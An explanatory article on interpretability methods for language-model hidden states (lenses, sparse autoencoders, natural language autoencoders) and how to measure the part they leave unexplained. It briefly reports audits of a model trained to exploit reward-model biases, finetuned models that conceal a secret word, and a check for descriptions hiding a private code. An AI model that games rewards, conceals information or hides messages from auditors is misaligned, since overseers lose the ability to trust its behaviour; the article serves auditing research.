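# The unexplained part of a language model's hidden state, and how to measure, bound and test it

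## Hidden states and the methods that translate them

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To get from the input text to a prediction, the model computes a long series of vectors, each a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers call these vectors hidden states or activations. People can't read them directly, so researchers in interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) have built methods that turn a hidden state into something readable, such as a score, a list of words or a paragraph of English. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes one of these methods as a common tool in the audits that companies run before they release a model.

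None of the methods recovers the whole vector. An auditor who reads the translation therefore wants to know how much it leaves out and whether the model uses the missing part. Both questions depend on what a hidden state is and what each method does with it.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, often several dozen. The model keeps a running vector at each position in its input, with one position per token. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for the token. Each layer then computes updates and adds them to the vector. Attention blocks compute updates from the vectors at the current and earlier positions, which is how information moves along the text, while MLP blocks (small feed-forward networks) work within a single position. After the last layer, the model normalises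 the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and adds to. The name comes from the residual connections, which carry a block's input past the block so that the block only has to supply a change. It does not refer to the unexplained part of the hidden state.

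A hidden state, written h, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. It usually contains several thousand numbers, according to *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,400 hidden states in a model with 34 layers. Most of the methods below take one state at a time.

Every later layer at the same position takes h as input, along with whatever the layers in between have added. Attention blocks at later positions can use it too. A small change to h at position t can therefore shift the model's final vector at t and at every later position, but never at an earlier one. This means that a part of h with no effect on the next word may still affect the text forty words later.

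### Probes and lenses

The simplest decoder is the linear probe. A researcher collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, records h for each, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is positive for the first group and negative for the second. The probe then computes this score for any new hidden state. *J-Space* gives the example of a probe for whether the text is in Spanish. A good probe shows that h contains enough information to tell whether a text has the property, but not that the model uses that information. Probes can also only find properties that researchers think to test for. The score isn't enough to reconstruct h, because in a space of 4,000 dimensions, fixing the score leaves 3,999 of them free.

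The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist published in 2020, needs no labels and no training. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and sends it straight through the machinery that normally handles the last one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

The output ranks the vocabulary by how likely the model would be to predict each token if the remaining layers added nothing. This works fairly well in late layers. In earlier layers it often gives gibberish, because the layers also change the coordinates in which the model represents things, and W_U fits only the final coordinates. To correct for this, the tuned lens fits a linear map at each layer, trained to match the model's eventual prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by Anthropic, reports that this objective tends to make the readout show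 the final answer and miss the unspoken steps before it.

The same study introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which corrects the coordinates by cause and effect. Suppose someone nudges h slightly at layer ℓ and position t. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and moves the final vector at position t′, where t′ is t or any later position. For small nudges the relation is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes up the model's general tendency to voice a concept with whatever the concept happens to be doing in that prompt. The researchers therefore averaged over source positions, later positions and a thousand prompts:

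J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t) ], averaged over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

This gives one square matrix per layer. To read a state, multiply by J_ℓ first and then proceed as before:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. *J-Space* compares the logit lens with the J-lens on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26 of 34. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24. This is only one prompt, but it illustrates how the J_ℓ correction can make a word readable at earlier layers.

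The J-lens also assigns each vocabulary token a direction in the residual stream. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes this direction as v_t = J_ℓᵀ u_t, where u_t is token t's row of the unembedding matrix, with the linear part of the final normalisation folded in. Apart from a scaling factor, the token's score is the inner product of v_t and h.

There are two ways to use these directions, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) employs both. One is to rank the tokens by score and read the top of the list. This yields a label, since countless different vectors share the same top ten words. (The complete set of scores would pin down the direction of h, provided the matrices lose no dimension along the way. But nobody reads a hundred thousand numbers.)

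The other way is to look for a handful of token directions whose weighted sum comes close to h:

r = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

A search procedure called gradient pursuit picks the tokens and their weights. Here the output includes a vector, r, that can be compared with h. The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can express using at most k tokens, with k usually no more than 25. The limit is needed because a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. A sum with unlimited tokens and negative weights could match practically any vector, so we would learn nothing about h from the match. With the limit, r captures only a small part of h. The dictionary also has only one entry per token, which makes concepts that need several tokens awkward to express.

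### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns its own dictionary. The motive is the superposition hypothesis, on which a model represents far more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2023. The version that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on the open Qwen3 models has the standard form:

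f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

r = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns h into a much longer list f, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. The function σ sets most of the entries to zero. The second line rebuilds the state as r, the sum of the active features' directions (columns of W_dec), weighted by f, plus a constant vector. The SAE literature calls this second half "the decoder", but in the wider sense used here, the whole SAE is the decoder. For Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and aimed for an average of 80 or 160 active at once.

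Training minimises a loss with two terms that pull against each other:

‖h − r‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total size of the entries in f, so that few of them stay active. He and colleagues used a variant called JumpReLU, which zeroes every entry below a learned threshold and penalises the number of active entries instead of their total size.

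Nothing in this loss rewards features that a person can understand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the names come after training, when a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes down what they have in common. Such a name may describe something that only correlates with the feature. The SAE computes its reconstruction r from the numbers in f, not from the names. If 80 features are active and only 50 have a usable name, r still draws on all 80, so the gap between h and r understates what someone who reads only the names is missing.

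### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, must reconstruct a hidden state from the words that describe it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from the model under study.

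The first model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. At one marked place in the prompt, h, rescaled to a set size, replaces a token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages of text. The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a vector) converts its hidden state at the last token into r. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the reconstructor is there because nobody knows what a hidden state really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. Researchers can instead check whether the description is enough to recover the state.

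Both models train together to reduce the average of ‖h − r‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and true hidden states as targets. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sample of discrete words, which gradients can't pass through. For each h, it writes a group of candidate descriptions (eight in Bazzani and Mossing's setup). Each candidate's reward is minus its reconstruction error, and training raises the probability of those with higher rewards.

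Untrained copies fail at this. The verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never been given a mid-layer hidden state in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a supervised warm start. They cut text snippets at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be attending to there. They trained the verbalizer to produce those descriptions from the hidden states, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

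The warm start also gets the verbalizer to write readable English. Squared error doesn't measure readability, and in some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. During reinforcement learning, a penalty helps preserve the style. It measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have drifted from those it had just after the warm start, and training balances that drift against the reconstruction error.

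However, these two devices can ensure only that the text is fluent. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, on Qwen2.5-7B, an NLA started from wholly implausible descriptions reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as one with a plausible start, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. NLAs with an ordinary warm start also make false statements.

Training normalises all the vectors to length one. The comparison therefore scores only the reconstruction's direction, not its length, as Denamganaï (2026) notes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Comparing r with the original h requires restoring r's length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they patched a rebuilt state into a running model, by scaling it to the length of the state it replaced.

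In Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA, the verbalizer receives states from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B and a pooled vector from earlier positions, but the reconstructor still rebuilds only the layer 24 state. A good match at layer 24 therefore no longer shows that the text came from that state alone.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also describes hidden states in English, but only in response to a question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take hidden states as part of a prompt. The prompt names the layer, contains one placeholder token for each state, and ends with a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. Early in the oracle's computation, the method scales each state to the length of the oracle's vector at the matching placeholder and adds it to that vector. Training used about a million examples of three kinds: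 questions about a system prompt, yes-or-no classification, and prediction of the tokens just before or after the recorded states.

An oracle answers in text, and no second model turns that text back into a vector. The answer also depends on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles from their verbalizers and found that rewording the question changed scores by as much as ten percentage points. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another reason oracles are hard to evaluate. An oracle may infer the surrounding text from the hidden state and then answer from that text, as any reader of the text could.

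### Reconstruction and leftover

Probes, ranked word lists and activation oracles thus give only a label. The sparse J-lens sum, the SAE and the NLA each give a vector r. The leftover, e = h − r, is strictly defined only for decoders that give such a vector.

You can always turn a label into a vector by adding a step, such as projecting h onto a probe's direction w. The leftover then depends on the choice of step as well as on the probe.

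As a toy example, let the hidden state be h = (3, −1, 2), and let the dictionary hold three directions, one along each axis, with only nonnegative weights allowed. If the decoder may use one direction, its best reconstruction is (3, 0, 0), and the leftover is (0, −1, 2). With two directions, the reconstruction becomes (3, 0, 2), and the leftover shrinks to (0, −1, 0). A third direction doesn't help, because it would need a negative weight.

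A leftover can contain the decoder's mistakes as well as its omissions. Suppose an NLA reconstructs the same state as (2, 1, 2), so its leftover is (1, −2, 0). The 1 is content that the description did not convey. The −2 is partly a correction, because the reconstruction has a positive number where h has a negative one.

In every one of these cases the two parts add up exactly to the original state:

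h = r + e

The identity holds for any r, even a bad one, so by itself it doesn't measure how good a decoder is. For a fixed hidden state, e changes with the decoder and its budget.

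## Deciding what counts as unexplained, unreadable or ignored

Suppose an auditor's decoder leaves 30% of the variance in a model's hidden state unexplained. The auditor can't tell from that number whether a better decoder would recover the missing part, or whether the model would behave differently without it. This section uses the terms "unexplained", "unreadable" and "ignored" to keep these questions separate.

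A component of the hidden state is unexplained if no decoder tried so far accounts for it, so a later decoder could still explain it.

A component is unreadable if no decoder of a stated kind, working within a stated budget, could account for it. Failed attempts to decode a component can't prove that it is unreadable, because the definition also covers decoders that nobody has built yet. A proof has to cover every decoder of that kind within the budget.

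A component is ignored if changing it shifts the model's output by no more than a stated tolerance on stated inputs. This definition does not involve decoders.

An inequality connects the first two terms. Let T be the decoders tried, and let K be all decoders of the same kind and budget. Then

lowest FVU over K ≤ lowest FVU over T

where FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained. Researchers can measure only the right-hand side. A measured leftover is therefore an upper limit on the unreadable share, and trying more decoders can only lower it.

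The unexplained component is what remains after combining the outputs of every decoder tried, since different decoders can recover different parts of the hidden state. If an SAE recovers 50% of the variance and an NLA recovers a different 20%, they leave 50% and 80% unexplained separately, but only 30% together.

### A state in four parts

Take a hidden state made of four independent parts that lie along perpendicular directions:

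| Part | Variance | Does the decoder recover it? | Does the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | yes | yes |
| B | 2 | yes | no |
| C | 2 | no | no |
| D | 1 | no | yes |

The total variance is 10. The decoder recovers A and B, so its FVE (fraction of variance explained) is 0.7 and the unexplained share is 0.3. Two thirds of the unexplained variance is C, which has no effect on the output, so the share that is both unexplained and used is 0.1.

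That 0.1 may still determine the answer. Suppose the later layers compute a score s = a + 3d from the values of A and D, both with mean zero, and the model answers "yes" when s is positive. On one input, a = 2 and d = −1, so s = −1 and the model answers "no". Someone who reads the decoder's report sees a = 2 and wrongly predicts "yes".

Such mistakes are common in this example. The variance of s is 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, of which D supplies 9. If the values follow normal distributions, a reader who sees A and B predicts the answer correctly about 70% of the time, and one who sees only D, which accounts for a tenth of the state's variance, does so about 80% of the time. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

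FVE can also rank decoders in the wrong order. A decoder that recovers A and D captures everything the model uses, but it scores 0.6, below the first decoder's 0.7. The first decoder gets 0.2 of its score from B, and a perfect description of B doesn't help explain the answer.

Real models also show a mismatch between variance and influence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* splits concept vectors into a J-space component, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. In one experiment, a model was asked to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and each component was then changed to try to swap in another item, with both changes scaled to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space component and in 5% with the remainder.

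Here the decoder explains the small part. But the task was to name a word, and the J-lens is designed to find the directions that lead to naming words. The study also found that models still write fluently and parse their input when the J-space is suppressed, so they must use some of the remainder for other things.

### Why "unreadable" needs a limit on the decoder

The identity map returns r = h for every state, so its FVE is 1, but we learn nothing from it. Writing the vector out in English ("the first number is 0.031, the second is −1.27") doesn't help.

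A length limit rules out this trick but not others. Someone could number a million test states, have the verbalizer print each state's number, and have the reconstructor look up the matching vector. Twenty bits per state would be enough for a perfect score. The lookup fails on any state outside the table, which is one reason to test decoders on new inputs.

Šekrst and Geld point out that a sentence can identify a state without explaining it. They imagine a description with two clauses: the state becomes active on words like "sorry", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause is enough for the reconstructor to identify the state, the second adds nothing to the score. A false second clause would lower the score only to the extent that its wording shifted the reconstruction. "Explained" in FVE therefore means "recovered", and checking whether the text is readable and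 true requires a separate test.

The J-lens dictionary can leave nothing over for a different reason. With unlimited tokens and weights of either sign, it can match practically any h, and the same h can be labeled in more than one way. For example, the vector (1, 1) on a map is one step "east" plus one step "north", or a single longer step "northeast".

Under the J-space limit, a vector's J-space component is the closest approximation that a sum of k tokens can give, and the remainder is unread. The J-space study used a k of 16 for the concept vectors and calls the choice of k "somewhat arbitrary". A larger k can move variance from the unread part to the read part without any change in the model.

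Even at a fixed k, the measured leftover may be larger than the smallest one possible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are nearly 10¹⁰⁰ sets of 25, so no search can check them all. Gradient pursuit finds a good set quickly but may miss the best one. Whatever it leaves over is unexplained, but some of that might be readable with a better set of the same size.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built this dependence on the reader into the definition of information. Choose a family V of predictors that the reader may use. The remaining uncertainty about Y, given X, is the lowest average surprise that any member of the family can achieve:

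H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ]

The usable information is the improvement over the best prediction without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, this quantity equals the fraction of variance explained times the total variance. In the four-part example, with the decoder's report as X and the hidden state as Y, that is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

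Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's sense, the message contains full information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it reveals almost nothing to someone who can't break the code. Enlarging the family V can only reduce the remaining uncertainty, so something unreadable with one family may be readable with a larger one.

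*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues against limiting the decoder, or probe, when measuring how much information about grammar the vectors of BERT, an early language model, contain. Every probe gives a lower bound on this mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so the paper recommends always using the strongest probe available.

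Pimentel and colleagues themselves pointed out a problem with their advice. If a model gives each sentence its own unique vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, whether the model is good, bad or has random weights. They concluded that the field needs a formal definition of "ease of extraction", and any such definition brings back a limit on the decoder.

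### What the injectivity proof does and doesn't imply

Pimentel and colleagues assumed uniqueness. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for standard transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They showed that, with probability one, the map from prompts to last-token hidden states is injective, meaning that different prompts give different hidden states. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth (real-analytic) components, randomly drawn initial weights, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes below one.

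The proof takes two different prompts and defines g(θ) as the squared distance between their states when the model has weights θ. Every component of the model is analytic, so g is too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One choice of weights that gives the prompts different states rules out the first case, and such weights can be constructed, for instance by making an attention head attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state.

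There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all of them at once. Training doesn't undo it, because a gradient step can't map a region of possible weights that has volume into the zero-volume set where states coincide.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched six models for collisions, which they counted as pairs of prompts whose hidden states were less than 0.000001 apart. They compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about five billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.129 apart in the middle of the model.

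Their algorithm SIPIT recovers the prompt one token at a time, trying candidate tokens in the model at each position until one reproduces the observed state. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error. SIPIT needs the states at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which also starts from the states at all positions, likewise treats the difficulty as computational, since injectivity guarantees a single correct answer.

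The hidden state h therefore retains all the information in the prompt. The model also computes h from the prompt alone, so an unlimited decoder could work out the prompt from h, rerun the model and account for every number in h, leaving an unreadable share of zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is true in Shannon's sense, but it doesn't show that the model has computed anything from that information. A prompt containing the product of two 150-digit primes determines both primes, and so does the hidden state, even if the model can't do the arithmetic needed to find them.

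Injectivity also doesn't show that the model uses what distinguishes two prompts. In the four-part example, two prompts could have states that differ only in part C. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) separates the two properties with one matrix for the directions in which the states of different prompts differ and another for the directions in which small changes move the output.

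The theorem also doesn't cover the leftover. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are invertible only for actual inputs. A leftover is a difference between two vectors, and usually no prompt produces it as a state. Two prompts that differ only in part A have different states but the same leftover, (c, d).

The proof treats states as exact real numbers, but models usually round each number to about 16 bits. A state of 4,096 such numbers has 65,536 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible token sequences than possible states, so some sequences must share a state. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, and the searches on real text found no such collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no exact collisions, but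 its measure of how well states stay separated could shrink substantially with longer contexts and coarser number formats.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that claims about use need a limit too. The paper examined causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher chooses a map that locates the algorithm's variables in the hidden state, swaps one variable between two runs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

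Sutter and colleagues proved that any network can be mapped to any algorithm if its hidden states are injective and a few other conditions hold. They then tested language models with random weights on finding the recipient in sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to". These models can't do the task, but with nonlinear maps they scored 100% on the swap test. Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the problem. Without some such restriction, a researcher can make "the model uses this component" true of almost anything by choosing a suitable definition of the component.

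### Quoting the input

The injectivity result also makes a perfect but useless natural language autoencoder possible in principle. Its verbalizer recovers the prompt from h and outputs it word for word. Its reconstructor runs that text through the model's early layers and takes the state at the last position, which is exactly h, so the FVE is 1.

This description is fully readable, but the auditor already has the prompt and still doesn't know what the model had inferred from it by that layer or which part of it affects the answer.

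Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this failure input inversion. Their NLAs sometimes quote sentences from the input, although quotation doesn't dominate. The NLAs can't quote a whole context during training because the descriptions stay under 500 tokens and the contexts are longer. That limit wouldn't prevent them from quoting all of a 100-token prompt.

They also considered whether the descriptions might be in a private code that only the reconstructor can interpret. To test for this, they rewrote descriptions by shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on ordinary meaning. The test wouldn't detect descriptions that quote the input, though, because a French translation of the input still conveys most of it.

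### What to fix before measuring

A researcher who chooses the settings after seeing the results can make the leftover look large or small, so it is better to fix them in advance, starting with the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Descriptions from an NLA just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models. Descriptions from NLAs two thirds of the way through didn't, although they often mentioned the specific biases.

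FVE depends on the inputs because it divides by the variance across them. Suppose the test prompts are so alike that the variance of part A drops from 5 to 1. The decoder still recovers A and B and misses C and D, but its FVE falls from 7/10 to 3/6.

The next choices are the kind of decoder and its budget, which is the number of active features for an SAE, k for a J-lens sum, or the number of tokens for a text. A text budget should be well below the length of the prompts, so that the text can't just quote them. The budget also needs a readability test. For an SAE, the test could be to rebuild h using only features whose names correctly predict when they are active on new text. For an NLA, it could require that descriptions keep most of their FVE after paraphrasing and let a reader predict something about the model's behaviour that the prompt alone doesn't reveal.

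Calling a component "ignored" requires choosing how to change it (setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input), which outputs to compare, and how much difference to tolerate. Bell measures the change in next-token probabilities as a KL divergence, in nats. A divergence of 0.06 nats means that the altered model assigns about 6% less probability, on a geometric average, to the tokens the original would produce.

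Bell used small gradients to find the 128 middle-layer directions to which the model's loss was most sensitive, then removed them all. The output moved by 0.06 nats in Mistral-7B and by 0.20 in Qwen3-14B. With a tolerance of 0.1, the component counts as ignored in Mistral-7B but not in Qwen3-14B. Removing such sensitive directions had an oddly small effect, which suggests that results from small nudges may not carry over to removal. Bell also warns that the 200 calibration examples were too few to identify the directions reliably.

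The tolerance should apply to each input as well as to the average. If the change is zero on 99 prompts and 5 nats on one, the average is 0.05 nats, which passes, even though the model may have given a completely different answer on that one prompt.

A complete claim about a leftover might read: "At layer 24, over 10,000 new customer-service chats, gradient pursuit with 25 token directions did not recover this component. Replacing it with its average changed the probabilities of each of the next 50 tokens by at most 0.1 nats in every chat." The first sentence means that the component is unexplained, and the second means that it is ignored. To call it unreadable, the researcher would also have to show that no other set of 25 token directions could recover it.

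## Measuring the fraction left over

A single leftover is a vector with thousands of entries. To summarise many of them in one number, researchers average their squared length over a set of hidden states and divide by how much the states vary in the first place:

FVU = E‖h − r‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

FVE = 1 − FVU

Here h̄ is the mean hidden state, and E is the average over the test states. The denominator is the error of a decoder that always outputs h̄. That decoder has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. A decoder's FVE is negative if its reconstructions are further from the true states than h̄ is.

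Both averages come before the division. Computing a fraction for each coordinate and then averaging the fractions can give a very different answer. Suppose the decoder fully recovers a coordinate with variance 9 and completely misses one with variance 1. The pooled FVE is 0.9, but the average of the two coordinates' FVEs is 0.5. The NLA and SAE scores below all use the pooled version.

Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same decoder and report quite different numbers, because the result also depends on which mean they subtract, which tokens they count, whether they keep the vectors' lengths, and how many descriptions they sample.

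### Which mean to subtract

Denamganaï tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on real chat conversations and found that its reconstructions pointed about 22 degrees away from the true states. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance depends only on the angle θ between them:

‖h − r‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

An angle of 22 degrees gives a squared error of 0.146. To get an FVE, we also need the variance, which for unit vectors is 1 − ‖h̄‖². The more the states point in a common direction, the longer their mean and the smaller the variance:

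| Squared length of the mean | Variance | FVE for a 22-degree miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.46 |

The reconstructions are equally close to the true states in every row. In the last row, a decoder that always output the mean would get closer to them.

Another of Denamganaï's measurements suggests that the first row is far off for this NLA. When the reconstructor received the description of a different conversation, its error grew by about 24 degrees, to roughly 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the error should have been close to 90 degrees without a shared mean.

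This gives a rough upper bound on the FVE. The average cosine between a state and an unrelated reconstruction equals the inner product of the mean state and the mean reconstruction. The mean reconstruction can't be longer than one, so if the average cosine is cos 46° ≈ 0.70, the mean state must be at least 0.70 long. The mean then accounts for at least about half of the squared length, which puts the FVE at roughly 0.7 or lower. The estimate is loose because it treats an average angle as if every case had that angle. It also applies only to states two tokens before the end of a conversation, which probably resemble one another more than states from throughout a text.

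Some researchers don't subtract a mean at all. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, scored SAEs for five open models by dividing the squared error by the average of ‖h‖². They call the result explained variance, as is customary, but note that it is really the fraction of the squared length that the SAE recovers. If the mean holds a share q of the average squared length, the two kinds of score are related by

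uncentred score = 1 − (1 − q) × FVU

With q = 0.5, a decoder that always outputs the mean has an uncentred score of 0.5, and an uncentred score of 0.7 corresponds to an FVE of only 0.4. SAEs can easily reach an uncentred score of 0.5 without any active features, because the constant vector in their reconstruction can supply the mean.

The FVE also depends on whether the mean being subtracted is taken over a whole collection of texts or over a single text. Cagnetta and Acevedo also split each state into the average for its text and a deviation from that average, and the average grows in the deeper layers. Suppose differences between these text averages make up 30% of the variance across a large collection. A decoder that conveys only the general character of each text could then reach an FVE of 0.3 over the collection, but it would score zero within any one text because it would give the same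 reconstruction at every token. An auditor who wants to know what changes from one token to the next should therefore measure the variance within a single transcript.

The mean and variance can also come from a different set of states than the one being tested. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether an NLA trained for one model still works on finetuned versions of it. They computed the mean and variance once, from the original model's states on neutral prompts, and used those values throughout, so a change in FVE reflects only a change in the reconstruction error.

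For 20 versions of Qwen2.5-7B that each conceal a secret word, the original NLA's FVE was about 0.1 higher on average than for the original model. For the equivalent versions of Llama-3.3-70B, FVE was 0.31 lower on prompts related to the secret word. On those prompts, finetuning had moved Llama's states by a median squared distance of 0.72 times the neutral variance, compared with 0.30 for Qwen. Distance doesn't fully explain the difference, because Gemma-3-27B's states moved by 0.52 but its FVE fell by only about 0.05.

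The rise for Qwen doesn't necessarily mean that the NLA conveys more of what varies in the finetuned models. Suppose the squared error is 0.1 and the fixed variance is 0.5, which gives an FVE of 0.8. If the finetuned model's own states have a variance of 0.2, the same error gives an FVE of 0.5 when computed with that variance. The fixed denominator lets us compare errors between models, but we need a model's own variance to find the share of its variation that the text conveys.

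### A few very long vectors

Squared error weights long vectors heavily. In some models, a few tokens have hidden states ten to a hundred times longer than any others, which researchers call massive activations. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the first token of every text was one of these tokens. In Qwen3-8B, a text sometimes had a second, such as a digit, from the middle of the network on.

A single token with a very long state can decide the score. Suppose a decoder misses 20% of the squared length of each state for 999 tokens, all with states of length 1. Its uncentred score is 0.80. Adding one token with a state of length 100 raises the score to 0.97 if the decoder misses 1% of that state's squared length, but lowers it to 0.53 if the decoder misses half. The decoder's performance on the other 999 tokens is the same in both cases.

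In practice, these tokens accounted for essentially all of the SAEs' reconstruction error at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, although they made up less than 0.1% of all tokens.

Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore left out every token whose hidden state had a squared length more than 20 times the median for its layer. The exact threshold hardly mattered, because the long and ordinary states formed two widely separated groups. The rule removed at most 0.4% of tokens in four of the models and at most 0.9% in the fifth, Pythia-160M. It changed the score by less than 0.03 in every model except Qwen3-8B. Without these tokens, the SAEs scored above 0.7 in every layer of all five models and above 0.8 in most layers.

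Excluding tokens such as the first is sensible when measuring performance on ordinary tokens, but the score then doesn't cover the excluded ones. An auditor interested in the hidden state at the first token needs a separate score for it.

### Discarding length

NLAs handle long vectors differently, by rescaling every state to the same length before computing the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adopted this after experiments on Gemma-3-27B, which has rare states much longer than the rest. These states produced a few very large errors, and the researchers first tried to limit their effect by taking a logarithm in the verbalizer's reward. Once they normalised all the states, the logarithm was no longer needed for this. In informal experiments, removing it slowed training but gave better-written descriptions at the same FVE.

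The choice of common length does not affect the FVE. Blasi Núñez and colleagues scale each vector to a length of the square root of its number of dimensions instead of one, which multiplies the error and the variance by the same factor.

After rescaling, however, differences in length don't affect the FVE. Suppose a model's states point in one of two perpendicular directions and have length 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally common. A decoder always reconstructs the direction correctly but gives every state the average length of 2. On normalised vectors, its FVE is 1. On the original vectors, the mean squared error is 1 and the variance is 3, so the FVE is 0.67.

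An NLA's verbalizer receives only the rescaled hidden state, so it couldn't describe the original length even if training rewarded doing so. The NLA's FVE therefore measures how much of the variation in direction it recovers, and excludes variation in length from both the numerator and the denominator.

The length of a hidden state can affect what the model computes from it. Later layers add updates to the residual stream, and the same update turns a short vector further than a long one. An update of length 1 at right angles to the state turns a state of length 2 by 27 degrees, but a state of length 10 by only 6 degrees. Two states that are identical after normalisation can therefore point in different directions after the next layer.

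### Noise from sampling the text

An SAE gives the same reconstruction every time it processes a state, but a verbalizer usually doesn't, because it picks each word at random according to its probabilities. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample at temperature 1, which leaves those probabilities unaltered. Each description leads to a slightly different reconstruction, so some of the measured error comes from random sampling.

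We can separate this part out by sampling several descriptions of each state. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the reconstructions from different descriptions of the same h, and let r* be the average over all the descriptions that the verbalizer might write. The expected squared error of one reconstruction splits into two terms:

E‖h − rᵢ‖² = ‖h − r*‖² + E‖rᵢ − r*‖²

There is no cross term, because the deviations from r* average to zero. If we average n independent reconstructions before comparing them with h, the first term stays the same and the second shrinks by a factor of n. Dividing by the variance of the states gives

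FVU(n) = B + V/n

where B is the part that persists and V is the sampling noise in a single description.

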